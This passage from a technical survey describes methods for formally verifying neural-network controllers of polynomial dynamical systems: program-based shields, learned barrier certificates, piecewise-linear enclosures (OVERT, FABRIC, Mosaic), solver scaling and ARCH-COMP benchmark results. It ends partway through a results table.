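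The Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shows the procedure with numbers. Its equations are

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + u

It starts anywhere with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2, and neither variable may exceed 5 in absolute value. The first sampled initial state was (−0.46, −0.36). Around it, the method found the program u = 0.39x − 1.41y, which mainly adds damping, and the invariant

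20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0

The invariant doesn't contain all the initial states. At (2.249, 2), for example, the left side is about 1,129. Starting from this state, the method found a second program, u = 0.88x − 2.34y, with another invariant of degree 4, whose polynomial is about −164 there. The second invariant also contains the corner (2.5, 2) of the start region. It doesn't contain the opposite corner (−2.5, −2), but the first one does, and together they cover the whole region.

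The final policy uses the first program whenever the state is in the first invariant, and the second program otherwise. It is safe because each program keeps the state inside its own invariant, so every next state lies in at least one of the two. Neither program alone is proven safe for all the initial states.

The procedure can run forever, since nothing stops the start regions from becoming ever smaller.

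### The program as a shield

A linear program is often a worse controller than the network it imitates, so Zhu and colleagues still use the network to control the system, with the program and its invariant as a shield. As in VELM, the shield allows the network's action only if the predicted next state is in the invariant, and otherwise substitutes the program's action. The program's action is always safe because the current state is in the invariant and the program keeps it there.

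In the running example, let the invariant be [−1, 1] with the verified program u = −2x, and suppose a badly trained network always outputs u = 2. At x = 0.5 the next state would be 0.7125, so the shield allows the action. At x = 0.9 it would be 1.1729, so the shield applies −1.8 instead, and the state moves to 0.7929. The shield starts intervening at about x = 0.757. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, it must intervene earlier, whenever the state predicted without the disturbance is outside [−0.9, 0.9].

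Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 benchmarks with 2 to 18 state variables and found a verified program for each. They simulated every network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Seven of the networks never failed and never triggered the shield. The other eight failed in between 8 and 371 runs, and the shield prevented all of these failures. Four of the eight show the range:

| Benchmark | State variables | Linear programs | Synthesis time | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
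|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

Even 93,703 interventions are fewer than 2% of the five million decisions in those runs. In the platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield acted several times in a row. For the oscillator with the filter, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The rest were unnecessary, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalty for unsafe states during the search.

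The shielded networks also performed better than the programs alone. The shielded cart-pole network settled in 681 steps on average, compared with 1,913 for the program.

The proof covers the program and the shielded system but not the network alone, which let the pendulum swing beyond its 23-degree limit in 60 of the 1,000 runs. The guarantee would therefore no longer hold if the shield were removed to save running time.

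Computing a new shield is also quicker than training a new network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole of the cart-pole by 0.15 metres, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. A new shield took 239 seconds to compute and prevented these failures with 8 interventions. Training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

### Degree and size

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients. The Gram matrix grows as well, with C(n + d/2, d/2) rows. For the platoon, Zhu and colleagues measured how long the search took at three degrees:

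| Degree of E | Coefficients of E | Distinct entries in the Gram matrix of E | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | 153 | 172.9 s |
| 4 | 4,845 | 11,781 | 540.2 s |
| 8 | 735,471 | 11.7 million | none found in two hours |

The search can also fail when the degree is too low. For the pendulum and a self-driving car with four state variables, it found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours. With degree 4, it took 22.6 seconds for the pendulum and 24 seconds for the car, and degree 8 took only about a second longer. A polynomial of degree 8 in two variables has just 45 coefficients.

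Higher-degree polynomials allow larger invariants, so the shield intervenes less often. Going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by 24% for the pendulum but only by 4% for the car. The shield evaluates the polynomial at every step, and the higher degree raised the extra running time for the car from 7% to 27%.

The degree of the transition model affects the size of the Gram matrix as much as the degree of E does. If the model has degree 3, E(x′) has three times the degree of E. With four state variables and an E of degree 4, the Gram matrix for E(x′) has 210 rows, compared with 15 for a linear model. The continuous-time condition needs only 35 rows in this case, because ∇E · f has degree 6, but a user who switches to it has to account for the sampled policy separately.

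In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Xiong and Jagannathan, two of the same researchers, tested the earlier tool on 20 linear systems with noise, some of them built from several copies of a smaller system. The tool found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of the 20.

The replacement method generates a family of linear controllers with a standard technique from control theory, switches between them every 100 steps, and computes the reachable states with matrix products, without searching for a certificate. It worked for up to 896 state variables and took about 49 minutes on average. But it requires linear dynamics, and its proofs cover at most 1,000 steps. To apply it to a polynomial model, the user would have to approximate the dynamics by a linear system and add the approximation error to the noise.

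The shield ran during training as well as afterwards. The shielded networks had no safety violations while they learned, whereas the unshielded ones had between 3 and about 3.5 million.

### Learned certificates

Another way to find E is to guess it from samples and check the guess with a solver. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner fits a candidate to a finite set of states, and a verifier checks it on the whole state space. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the learner adds that state to its samples and fits a new candidate.

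Suppose the running example starts in [−1, 1] and the unsafe states lie beyond ±2. A simple learner could propose an interval whose bound is halfway between the largest bound known to be necessary and the smallest known to be too large. Its first candidate is [−1.5, 1.5]. The solver returns x = 1.5, which leads to 1.6375, so 1.5 is too large. The next candidate is [−1.25, 1.25], and the solver returns unsat, since 1.25 leads to about 1.245. This takes two rounds, whereas removing bad states one layer at a time never got past the tipping point.

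Most learners use a neural network for E, because it can represent many more shapes than a low-degree polynomial. The training loss adds up how far each sample violates the conditions. For a Lyapunov function V, it is the average of relu(−V) plus the average of relu(dV/dt), so it is zero when V is not negative or increasing at any sample. Zero loss doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so the solver has to check those states.

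*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents the best-known tool of this kind. The user describes the system and the property in a short file and chooses the network's shape and the solver (Z3, cvc5 or dReal). If all the units compute squares, a network with one hidden layer is a quadratic polynomial, and Z3 can check it exactly on a polynomial system. For sigmoid or tanh units, the user needs dReal.

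Fossil can also train a controller alongside the certificate. This differs from verifying a finished policy, because it can train a controller that makes the proof easy. In the experiments, the controllers had one hidden layer with fewer than ten units.

Edwards and colleagues ran the tool ten times on each of 17 benchmarks. Sixteen had two or three state variables, and the tool succeeded in at least nine of the ten runs on each, mostly within a minute. The other had eight state variables, and the tool succeeded in seven runs, taking 124 seconds on average, about three quarters of it in the solver. The certificate for this system was a linear function, so the result does not show that the tool can find curved invariants in eight dimensions.

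Ren and Zhao tested Fossil on larger numbers of systems. They also tested PENBMI, a solver for the non-convex problem in which E and λ are both unknown, and a method of their own. Theirs trains a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a system's equations and write out a polynomial E. Mosek then looks for the multipliers, which is a convex problem because E is fixed. A wrong guess costs time but can't produce a false proof, apart from rounding. The success rates on 1,000 continuous-time systems were:

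| State variables | Language model and Mosek | PENBMI | Fossil 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |

Ren and Zhao built each of these systems by picking a random polynomial B and then choosing dynamics that never increase it. The dynamics combine motion down the slope of B with motion along its level sets. Every system therefore has a polynomial certificate, so each failure in the table means that a method did not find or confirm one. The language model was trained on 100,000 systems from the same generator, an advantage it might not have on a real closed loop.

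Some newer work changes the conditions a certificate must meet. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combines the learning loop with k-induction and finds certificates for discrete-time systems where the ordinary conditions fail. It derives the model from a single recorded trajectory. The solver is still the bottleneck, and Alavi and colleagues also note that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks.

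Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, treats barrier and Lyapunov functions as two cases of one idea, the neural proof. A neural proof consists of a proof rule, which lists conditions that imply the property to be proved, and a trained network that a solver has shown to meet those conditions. Other rules cover reaching a goal, program termination, and random systems.

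For a random system, a typical certificate is a supermartingale, a function whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. If such a function is never negative, is at least 1 on all unsafe states, and is at most 0.01 on all initial states, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. A proof can therefore cover unlimited time even when the policy's noise makes some failures possible.

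Abate calls scalability an acute need and describes a way to avoid the SMT solver, which is to use the samples that trained the certificate to compute a statistical bound on how often it fails. This bound requires no model of the system, but it allows a small probability of error.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) still requires a proof but adds a second way to obtain one. A language model proposes certificates, and the system sends each condition either to an SMT solver or to an agent that develops a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. On 81 given certificates, this approach confirmed 22 that SMT solvers alone had left unresolved. The paper also notes that the standard test suites consist mostly of polynomial systems with few variables, chosen to suit the solvers, so high success rates on them are weak evidence of how well a method would work on the larger systems that engineers build.

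## Linearising the polynomials so that network verifiers apply

A closed loop combines a network with many ReLU units and a transition model with products of variables, and few tools handle both well. Network verifiers can handle hundreds of ReLU units but accept only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, which rules out terms like x³. Exact polynomial solvers accept such terms but can't handle the many variables and cases that the ReLU units add. Bound propagation can handle both but has to split the state space into boxes. Another option is to enclose each polynomial between piecewise-linear bounds. The whole closed loop is then piecewise linear, so a network verifier or a mixed-integer solver can check it directly.

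### Enclosing x³ between straight lines

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for building such bounds that several later tools reuse. If a curve is convex, the straight line between two of its points (a secant) lies above the curve between those points, and a tangent lies below the curve everywhere. Since x³ is convex on [0, 1], secants give its upper bound there and tangents give its lower bound. The roles swap where a function is concave, so OVERT first splits each function where its curvature changes sign.

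With two pieces, the upper bound consists of one secant from 0 to a breakpoint and another from the breakpoint to 1. OVERT places the breakpoint so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible. This happens where the curve is parallel to the line between the two neighbouring points, here 0 and 1. That line has slope 1, so 3x² = 1 and the breakpoint is x = 0.577. The lower bound consists of the tangents at the two ends, y = 0 and y = 3x − 2, which meet at x = 2/3. Together they give

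3·relu(x − 0.667) ≤ x³ ≤ 0.333x + 1.577·relu(x − 0.577)

The upper bound is at most 0.106 above the curve, near x = 0.8, and the lower bound is at most 0.296 below it, at x = 2/3. Adding a third piece reduces these gaps to 0.047 and 0.087. In the running example, the transition model multiplies x³ by 0.1, so even the two-piece bounds change the next state by at most 0.03.

The bounds are made of ReLU units, so a verifier can treat them as a few extra units of the network. OVERT also moves both bounds slightly outwards to cover rounding errors. An unsat answer then proves safety for the original polynomial, but a sat answer may be spurious.

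The earlier goal was to bring every run from [−1, 1] to within 0.5 of zero in five steps, and the slowest run ends at 0.483. If every step uses the two-piece bounds above, they allow states as large as 0.509 after five steps, and the proof fails. OVERT avoids this by building new bounds at each step for the range of states still possible. After the first step that range is [−0.9, 0.9], and the new secants touch the curve at 0.9. In every step, the upper bound is exact at the largest state, so the method obtains the true maximum of 0.483.

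For longer formulas, OVERT assigns a new variable to each intermediate result, so that every nonlinear equation involves one function of one variable. A product xy involves two variables, so OVERT shifts both to make them positive and rewrites their product as exp(log x + log y), which takes three enclosures, each with its own error. For polynomial dynamics, the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 would need only two enclosures, both for squares.

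### Chaining steps forwards and backwards

OVERT encodes the network and the bounds as a mixed-integer program. Sidrane and colleagues first tried the network verifier Reluplex, but the mixed-integer program was faster.

Covering several steps takes the least computation if you compute a box around all possible next states and then start again from that box. Each box contains some states that the system cannot reach, and these errors compound. For example, if each step rotates a square by 45 degrees, eight steps bring it back to where it started. Drawing an upright box around the result after every step multiplies the side by √2, so the final box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Encoding all the steps in one program avoids this, but the program grows with every step. OVERT combines the two methods. For example, it might solve steps 1 to 5 together, draw a box, and continue from that box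 to step 15.

The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues shortens the chain further by also working backwards from the unsafe set or the goal. In the earlier bounded check, the initial states were [−1.3, 1.3] and the unsafe states lay beyond ±1.5. Working backwards gives the same limits as the repeated strengthening did: 1.416 for one step, 1.363 for two and 1.328 for three. Two forward steps from the initial states reach at most 1.350, which is below 1.363 but above 1.328. The first violation therefore comes at the fifth step, as before, but neither the forward nor the backward analysis had to cover more than three steps.

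With a disturbance, the two properties need different backward sets. To prove that runs avoid the unsafe set, the backward set must contain every state from which some run could enter the unsafe set, though it may include other states too. To prove that runs reach a goal, the backward set may contain only states from which every run ends in the goal, though it need not contain all of them.

FABRIC finds the large set by minimising and maximising each state variable, subject to the next state lying in the target. It starts with the full range of states, where the piecewise-linear bounds are loose. The resulting box becomes the new range, which tightens the bounds, and the calculation repeats until the box stops shrinking. On a six-variable aircraft model, the box after five backward steps had about 1/2,900 of the volume of the box from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, partly because HyBReach-MILP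 often hit its time limit and reported loose bounds.

The small set is harder to compute. The best of three methods samples states, keeps those from which the system is certain to enter the target, and fits the largest box among them. A forward analysis then has to prove that every state in the box leads into the target. Five steps took about an hour and a half on the aircraft model.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the combination on three benchmarks with networks of three sizes. They trained these networks to imitate a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning. For the largest networks, the times were:

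| Benchmark | State variables | ReLU units | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (actuated cart) | 4 | 600 | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle (car) | 4 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude (aircraft) | 6 | 384 | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward run checks both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the car, although it replaced only the last 3 of the 50 steps, and a little over twice as fast with the two smaller networks. On the aircraft it took about twice as long as the forward run, and it saved time only when checking the unsafe set alone. The aircraft model is the only one of the three with polynomial dynamics, since the others contain sines and cosines. The evidence that FABRIC helps on polynomial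 models is therefore mixed.

### Invariants from template polyhedra

These proofs cover only a finite horizon. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) shows that the same mixed-integer encoding can also prove safety for unlimited time when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. The method computes a set containing all possible states after each step. If a new set lies inside the earlier ones, no further states are possible. The union of the sets is then an inductive invariant, provided that it contains no unsafe state.

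Whether this ever happens depends on the shape of the sets. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra. The user lists some directions in advance, and the solver computes how far the set extends in each. In their example, one car follows another at a safe distance. Boxes limit the two positions separately but don't limit the distance between the cars, so they soon contain states in which the cars have collided. Octagons also limit sums and differences of pairs of variables, including this distance. But the cars drive on forever, so every new octagon lies further along the road and is never inside the earlier ones. A template that limits the distance and the speed difference, but not the absolute positions, solves both problems.

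The method handles nonlinear terms by dividing their inputs into cells and looking up each cell's output range in a table. These ranges are much looser than OVERT's bounds. With cells [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], the table allows x³ to be anything from 0.125 to 1 throughout the second cell, so the bound can be off by 0.875. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes ten cells of well-chosen widths, while OVERT's upper bound achieves about the same with two pieces.

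The networks, trained by reinforcement learning, had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each. Within 300 seconds per policy, the method proved all 11 policies for a bouncing ball safe, and 20 of 22 for the following car. When the car's sensors could be wrong by up to 0.05, the method proved only 5 of the 22 policies safe. Bacci and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the policies became unsafe. But their method proves safety, gives an inconclusive answer or runs out of time, so some of the other 17 policies may be safe.

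Cart-pole was the only nonlinear system. The method proved that the pole never tilts beyond 12 degrees for 3 of 6 policies with a time step of 0.02, and for 4 of 6 with a time step of 0.001. These proofs cover an unlimited number of steps, a large improvement on the earlier cart-pole proofs for decision trees, which covered at most about a hundred. However, the successful template contains only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position, so the proofs do not rule out the cart rolling off the end of its track.

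### A condition on the network alone

All these methods analyse the network and the dynamics together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) separates the two. Its approach, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which specifies the allowed actions in each state, and an existing proof that the system stays safe forever as long as it takes only allowed actions. One then only needs to show that the network always picks an allowed action, which can be done without analysing the dynamics.

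For the running example, let C be the interval [−1.25, 1.25]. An envelope can allow every action that keeps the next state in C. Multiplying the transition equation by 10 gives the condition

−12.5 ≤ 10x + x³ + u ≤ 12.5

Every state in C has an allowed action, since even at 1.25 the action −2 leads to 1.245. For |x| below about 0.96, the envelope allows every action from −2 to 2. Near the edge it is strict, and at x = 1.25 the action must be at most −1.953. To check a network, a verifier looks for a violation:

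∃ x: −1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 ∧ u = policy(x) ∧ (10x + x³ + u > 12.5 ∨ 10x + x³ + u < −12.5)

In this small example, the query is the earlier inductive check in another form. The separation is more useful when the dynamics are differential equations, because the next state may have no simple formula. The safety proof for the envelope then uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. An existing method, ModelPlex, turns the proved envelope into a formula that contains only the current state and the chosen action. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies this formula in every state of the envelope's invariant, the system with the network is as safe as the system with the envelope.

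As the first section showed, we can usually infer little about the closed loop from a property of the policy alone. This property is an exception because it comes from a proof about the dynamics. It also doesn't depend on the network, so the same formula can be reused after every retraining.

In cruise control, for example, the state consists of the distance p to the car in front and the relative velocity v, which is negative when the gap is closing. If the strongest possible braking is B, stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/(2B), so the invariant requires p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v². The envelope always allows full braking. It allows a different acceleration only if there will still be enough distance for an emergency stop at the next decision, T = 0.1 seconds later.

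With B = 100, p = 5 and v = −25, an emergency stop takes a distance of 3.125, so the state is inside the invariant. Keeping the same speed for 0.1 seconds would reduce the gap to 2.5, which is too short to stop in, so the envelope does not allow it. Teuber and colleagues found that one of their trained networks makes a mistake close to this state, and traced a run from there to a crash.

### Mosaic

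The formula from VerSAILLE contains terms such as v², often in long combinations of "and" and "or", and network verifiers accept neither. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which breaks the formula into linear queries in four stages without losing precision.

First, Mosaic uses OVERT to compute piecewise-linear bounds for each polynomial constraint. It adds these bounds to the formula and keeps the original constraint. For example, if v is between 0 and 50 and B = 100, then v²/(2B) is at most 12.5, so Mosaic can add the fact that p ≥ 12.5 implies p ≥ v²/(2B). Since every added fact is true, the new formula has the same solutions as the old one.

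Next, a SAT solver splits the network's input space into tiles that don't overlap. For each tile, it collects all the unsafe output combinations into a single query. This avoids repeated work, because most of a network verifier's work goes into computing the possible outputs for an input region. If three input regions have seven unsafe output ranges between them, Mosaic needs three runs, while handling each range separately would take seven, several of which would repeat the same work.

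The network verifier nnenum then checks the linear part of each query. When it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample region, which is a set of inputs over which each ReLU unit is either always on or always off. The network is therefore affine (a linear function plus a constant) on that region.

Finally, the SMT solver Z3 checks the original polynomial constraints on each counterexample region. The affine formula replaces the network, so the query contains no ReLU units and its only variables are the inputs. If Z3 finds a solution, the violation is real. Otherwise, Mosaic discards the region.

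The query for C = [−1.25, 1.25] needs this last stage if the upper bound on x³ is a single secant from 0 to 1.5, which gives x³ ≤ 2.25x. On the region from 1 to 1.25 the policy outputs −2, and the relaxed violation is 12.25x − 2 > 12.5. It has solutions above x = 1.184, so nnenum reports the region. Z3 then receives

1 ≤ x ≤ 1.25,  10x + x³ − 2 > 12.5

The left side of the second constraint reaches its maximum of about 12.453 at x = 1.25, so the answer is unsat and the counterexample was spurious.

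This exact check restores the completeness that linear bounds lose. The bounds can only add false violations, and each false violation lies in one of the network's finitely many linear regions. Z3 can in principle decide the polynomial question on each region, so once Mosaic has processed every region, it has either found a real violation or shown that none exists.

The worst case also improves. Let N be the number of ReLU units, I the number of inputs and M the number of constraints in the formula. Encoding the entire network for CAD takes time that can grow like

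2^(M + 2^(N + I))

while the bound for Mosaic is

2^(M + N + 2^I)

The network has at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off units, and each requires a CAD calculation in only I variables. The time is therefore singly rather than doubly exponential in the size of the network. It is still doubly exponential in the number of inputs, so the improvement is useful only because controllers tend to have many more units than inputs.

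### Collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied their tool, N³V, to neural networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. The ACAS Xu networks from the first section advise turns instead. Each vertical network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses one of nine advisories. The envelope came from earlier research on the same family of systems. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

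The study covered intruders in level flight, for all relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. There were eight cases, one for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First counterexample | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
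| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

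In one counterexample, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. A developer who only wants to know whether a network is safe can stop at the first counterexample. The remaining hours went into finding all the unsafe regions, which are useful for retraining or for deciding when a backup controller should take over.

Like a counterexample to induction, a violation of the envelope doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. Mosaic is complete for checking whether the network obeys the envelope, but not for checking whether the system is safe. This didn't affect the verdicts here, because Teuber and colleagues give a concrete near mid-air collision for each of the six unsafe cases.

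The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the linear bounds alone left spurious counterexamples. An incomplete tool would have stopped there with no answer. The two positive results are also limited, since they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict" and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both cases too.

The largest formula had up to 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints consistent with its "and" and "or" structure. Mosaic reduced these to about 19,000 queries. Discarding combinations that no real numbers can satisfy left about 67,000, and grouping those by tile reduced the number by another factor of 3.5.

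### Comparison with SMT solvers and closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues ran their comparisons on cruise control, which has only two inputs. They used reinforcement learning to train a network with four layers of 64 ReLU units, and N³V found unsafe actions on about 3% of the network's inputs. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe everywhere except at distances below 0.08 with low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over.

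They gave the same two questions to six other solvers, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Solver | Original network (unsafe) | Retrained network (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| N³V | sat, 87 s | unsat, 124 s |
| Z3 | unknown, 510 s | unknown, 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | unknown, 2,550 s | unknown, 2,269 s |
| cvc5 | timed out | timed out |
| MathSAT | timed out | timed out |
| dReal | timed out | timed out |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |

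None of these solvers has a special method for ReLU networks, so the result mainly shows how much harder the 256 units make the problem for them. N³V itself uses Z3, which can solve the polynomial constraints once the ReLU units are gone.

Adding more pieces to the linear bounds did not reliably speed up verification. On the original network, N³V took 228 seconds without bounds, 87 seconds with the coarsest setting, 300 with the next finer one and 139 with the finest. Finer bounds remove some spurious counterexamples but create more queries, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that their simplification of the bounds sometimes makes the finer settings less accurate.

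Four closed-loop tools, which compute reachable states step by step, did no better. On 0.009% of the state space, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned no result in any of the configurations tried. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. N³V took 124 seconds to prove it for the whole range of states and an unlimited time horizon. The comparison favours N³V, though, because it started from a finished proof about the dynamics, while the other tools had to analyse the dynamics themselves.

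Teuber and colleagues also tried to verify the network over unlimited time with NNV, by checking that no step leaves the invariant. NNV doesn't accept the curved boundary v² = 2Bp, so they replaced the invariant with a smaller set with straight sides. With one choice of settings, the check passed for part of the range even on the original network, which they knew to be unsafe. The smaller set left out the states near the curved boundary, where the network made most of its mistakes.

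In a third study, a Zeppelin had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network flew it for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found that the network chose potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space, and had confirmed 72 counterexample regions after about four hours. The crashes require particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind used for training and testing almost never produced.

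### What an envelope costs

VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Control engineers had studied this problem for years for aircraft and cruise control, and the invariant for cruise control is a textbook formula for stopping distance. Other envelopes take manual work in KeYmaera X, although a tool called CESAR can construct some of them automatically. For a polynomial model that nobody has studied, the user first has to find a set in which every state has a safe action. This is the same problem as in the previous section, except that the action isn't fixed.

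An envelope that is too cautious also rules out networks that would never have caused an accident, and the user then has to retrain the network or prove a more generous envelope. Teuber and colleagues also limit each variable to the range on which the network was trained. In cruise control this means distances up to 100, so the proof doesn't cover the network's behaviour if the car falls further behind.

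## What limits the size of problem that can be verified

A query can be slow because it has many state variables, a high polynomial degree, many network units, a long horizon or an inner universal quantifier (∀). Each of these slows some solvers far more than others. The right remedy depends on the cause, but a solver that hits its time limit doesn't report it. To find the cause, a practitioner simplifies one of these features at a time and measures the solving time again.

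### Finding the cause of a time-out

The simplified query is only for measuring solving time, and its answer proves nothing about the original. It should still have the answer the user expects from the original, because a solver can stop at the first solution of a sat query but has to rule out every state for unsat. In the running example with C = [−1.2, 1.2], fixing the policy at u = 0 removes the network but makes the query sat, since x = 1.2 then leads to 1.3728, which is outside C. Replacing the policy with u = −2x also removes the network but keeps the query unsat, so its solving time can be compared with the original's.

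If the query becomes fast without the network, the ReLU units were making it slow. They slow general SMT solvers the most. In the cruise control comparison, all six solvers without a special method for ReLU units failed on a network with 256 of them. Mixed-integer solvers are slowed only by units that can switch between active and inactive within the region, so shrinking the region speeds them up too.

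With solvers that split boxes, shrinking the region can also reveal a thin margin. If the query becomes fast when C shrinks from [−1.2599, 1.2599] to [−1.2, 1.2], it is better to keep the smaller set.

Adding state variables slows exact polynomial solvers the most, followed by solvers that split boxes into smaller ones. One can measure the effect by fixing one variable at a constant, substituting it everywhere and timing the query again. If fixing one of four variables makes the query 30 times faster and fixing two makes it 900 times faster, then adding two variables to the original four would probably make it about 900 times slower.

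A high polynomial degree mainly slows exact solvers, which have to compute discriminants and resultants, and sum-of-squares programs, whose matrices grow with the degree. Interval solvers hardly slow down, because x³ takes only one more multiplication than x². To test whether the degree is slowing a solver, one can replace the highest-degree term with a simpler one of similar size. For example, 0.1x³ can be replaced with 0.144x, which equals it at both ends of [−1.2, 1.2], and the query remains unsat.

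Timing the check for one step, two steps, three steps and so on shows how solving time grows with the horizon. If three steps take a second and each further step multiplies the time by ten, ten steps will take about 116 days. Such exponential growth is typical of SMT and mixed-integer encodings that put the whole run into one query. An inductive check avoids it if someone can find an invariant.

Most SMT solvers support an inner ∀ only partly, and many network verifiers don't accept it. To test whether the ∀ is why a solver fails on a query, one can replace the quantified action with a formula. For example, the solver may be searching for a state in C from which every action u leads out of C. If the running policy supplies u, the query no longer needs the ∀. An unsat answer then also settles the original question, because the policy provides a safe action for every state in C. A sat answer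 leaves the question open, since another action might still be safe.

### Propagating sets

Reachability tools such as CORA, NNV, POLAR and JuliaReach compute sets of reachable states rather than search for a violating run. They start with the set of initial states, compute a set that contains all possible next states, and repeat this until the horizon. If no computed set touches the unsafe states, the system is safe up to that horizon. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the description of the set stays about the same size.

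Many of these tools use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. With 12 state variables and 50 vectors, a zonotope takes 612 numbers to store, whereas cutting each side of a 12-dimensional box into ten pieces gives 10¹² boxes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. JuliaReach and POLAR enclose the states in Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an error interval.

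In the running example, let x = a with a between −1 and 1. A tool that records the action as −2a preserves its dependence on the state, which avoids the crude bound of 1.3 from the first section. But the degree of the polynomial in a triples with every step, so the tool eventually replaces the small high-degree terms with a new independent factor. Each replacement makes the computed set of states slightly larger than necessary, and Marzari and colleagues note that this looseness grows with the horizon.

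These tools therefore fail differently from constraint solvers. When a constraint solver fails, it usually runs out of time, while a reachability tool can finish in seconds with a set so large that it overlaps the unsafe states. This overlap doesn't prove that the system can reach an unsafe state. To find real violations, CORA first simulates random runs. If one is unsafe, CORA computes a guaranteed enclosure of that run, because simulations have rounding and integration errors.

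The network and the dynamics also call for different methods. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that some tools use the same representation for both, which preserves the relation between state and action but limits the network analysis to methods from control theory. Others analyse the two separately, which allows a fast network verifier but requires translating between two kinds of sets. Verifiers that analyse only the network avoid both problems, which is one reason they can handle much larger networks.

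### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the eighth edition of its category for neural network controllers, in which CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of alpha,beta-CROWN with Taylor models for the dynamics. Earlier entrants include POLAR, which was new in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, 2022), and NNV, which last appeared in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). No general constraint solver took part in 2025 or 2026, so the competition doesn't directly compare such solvers with these tools.

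The benchmarks include a car that has to keep its distance from a braking car, a cart on a spring (TORA), pendulums, a quadrotor that has to reach a given height and stay there, and a robot that has to avoid an obstacle. In the following table, a time means that the tool proved the property, and "unsafe" means that it found a real violation:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
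|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
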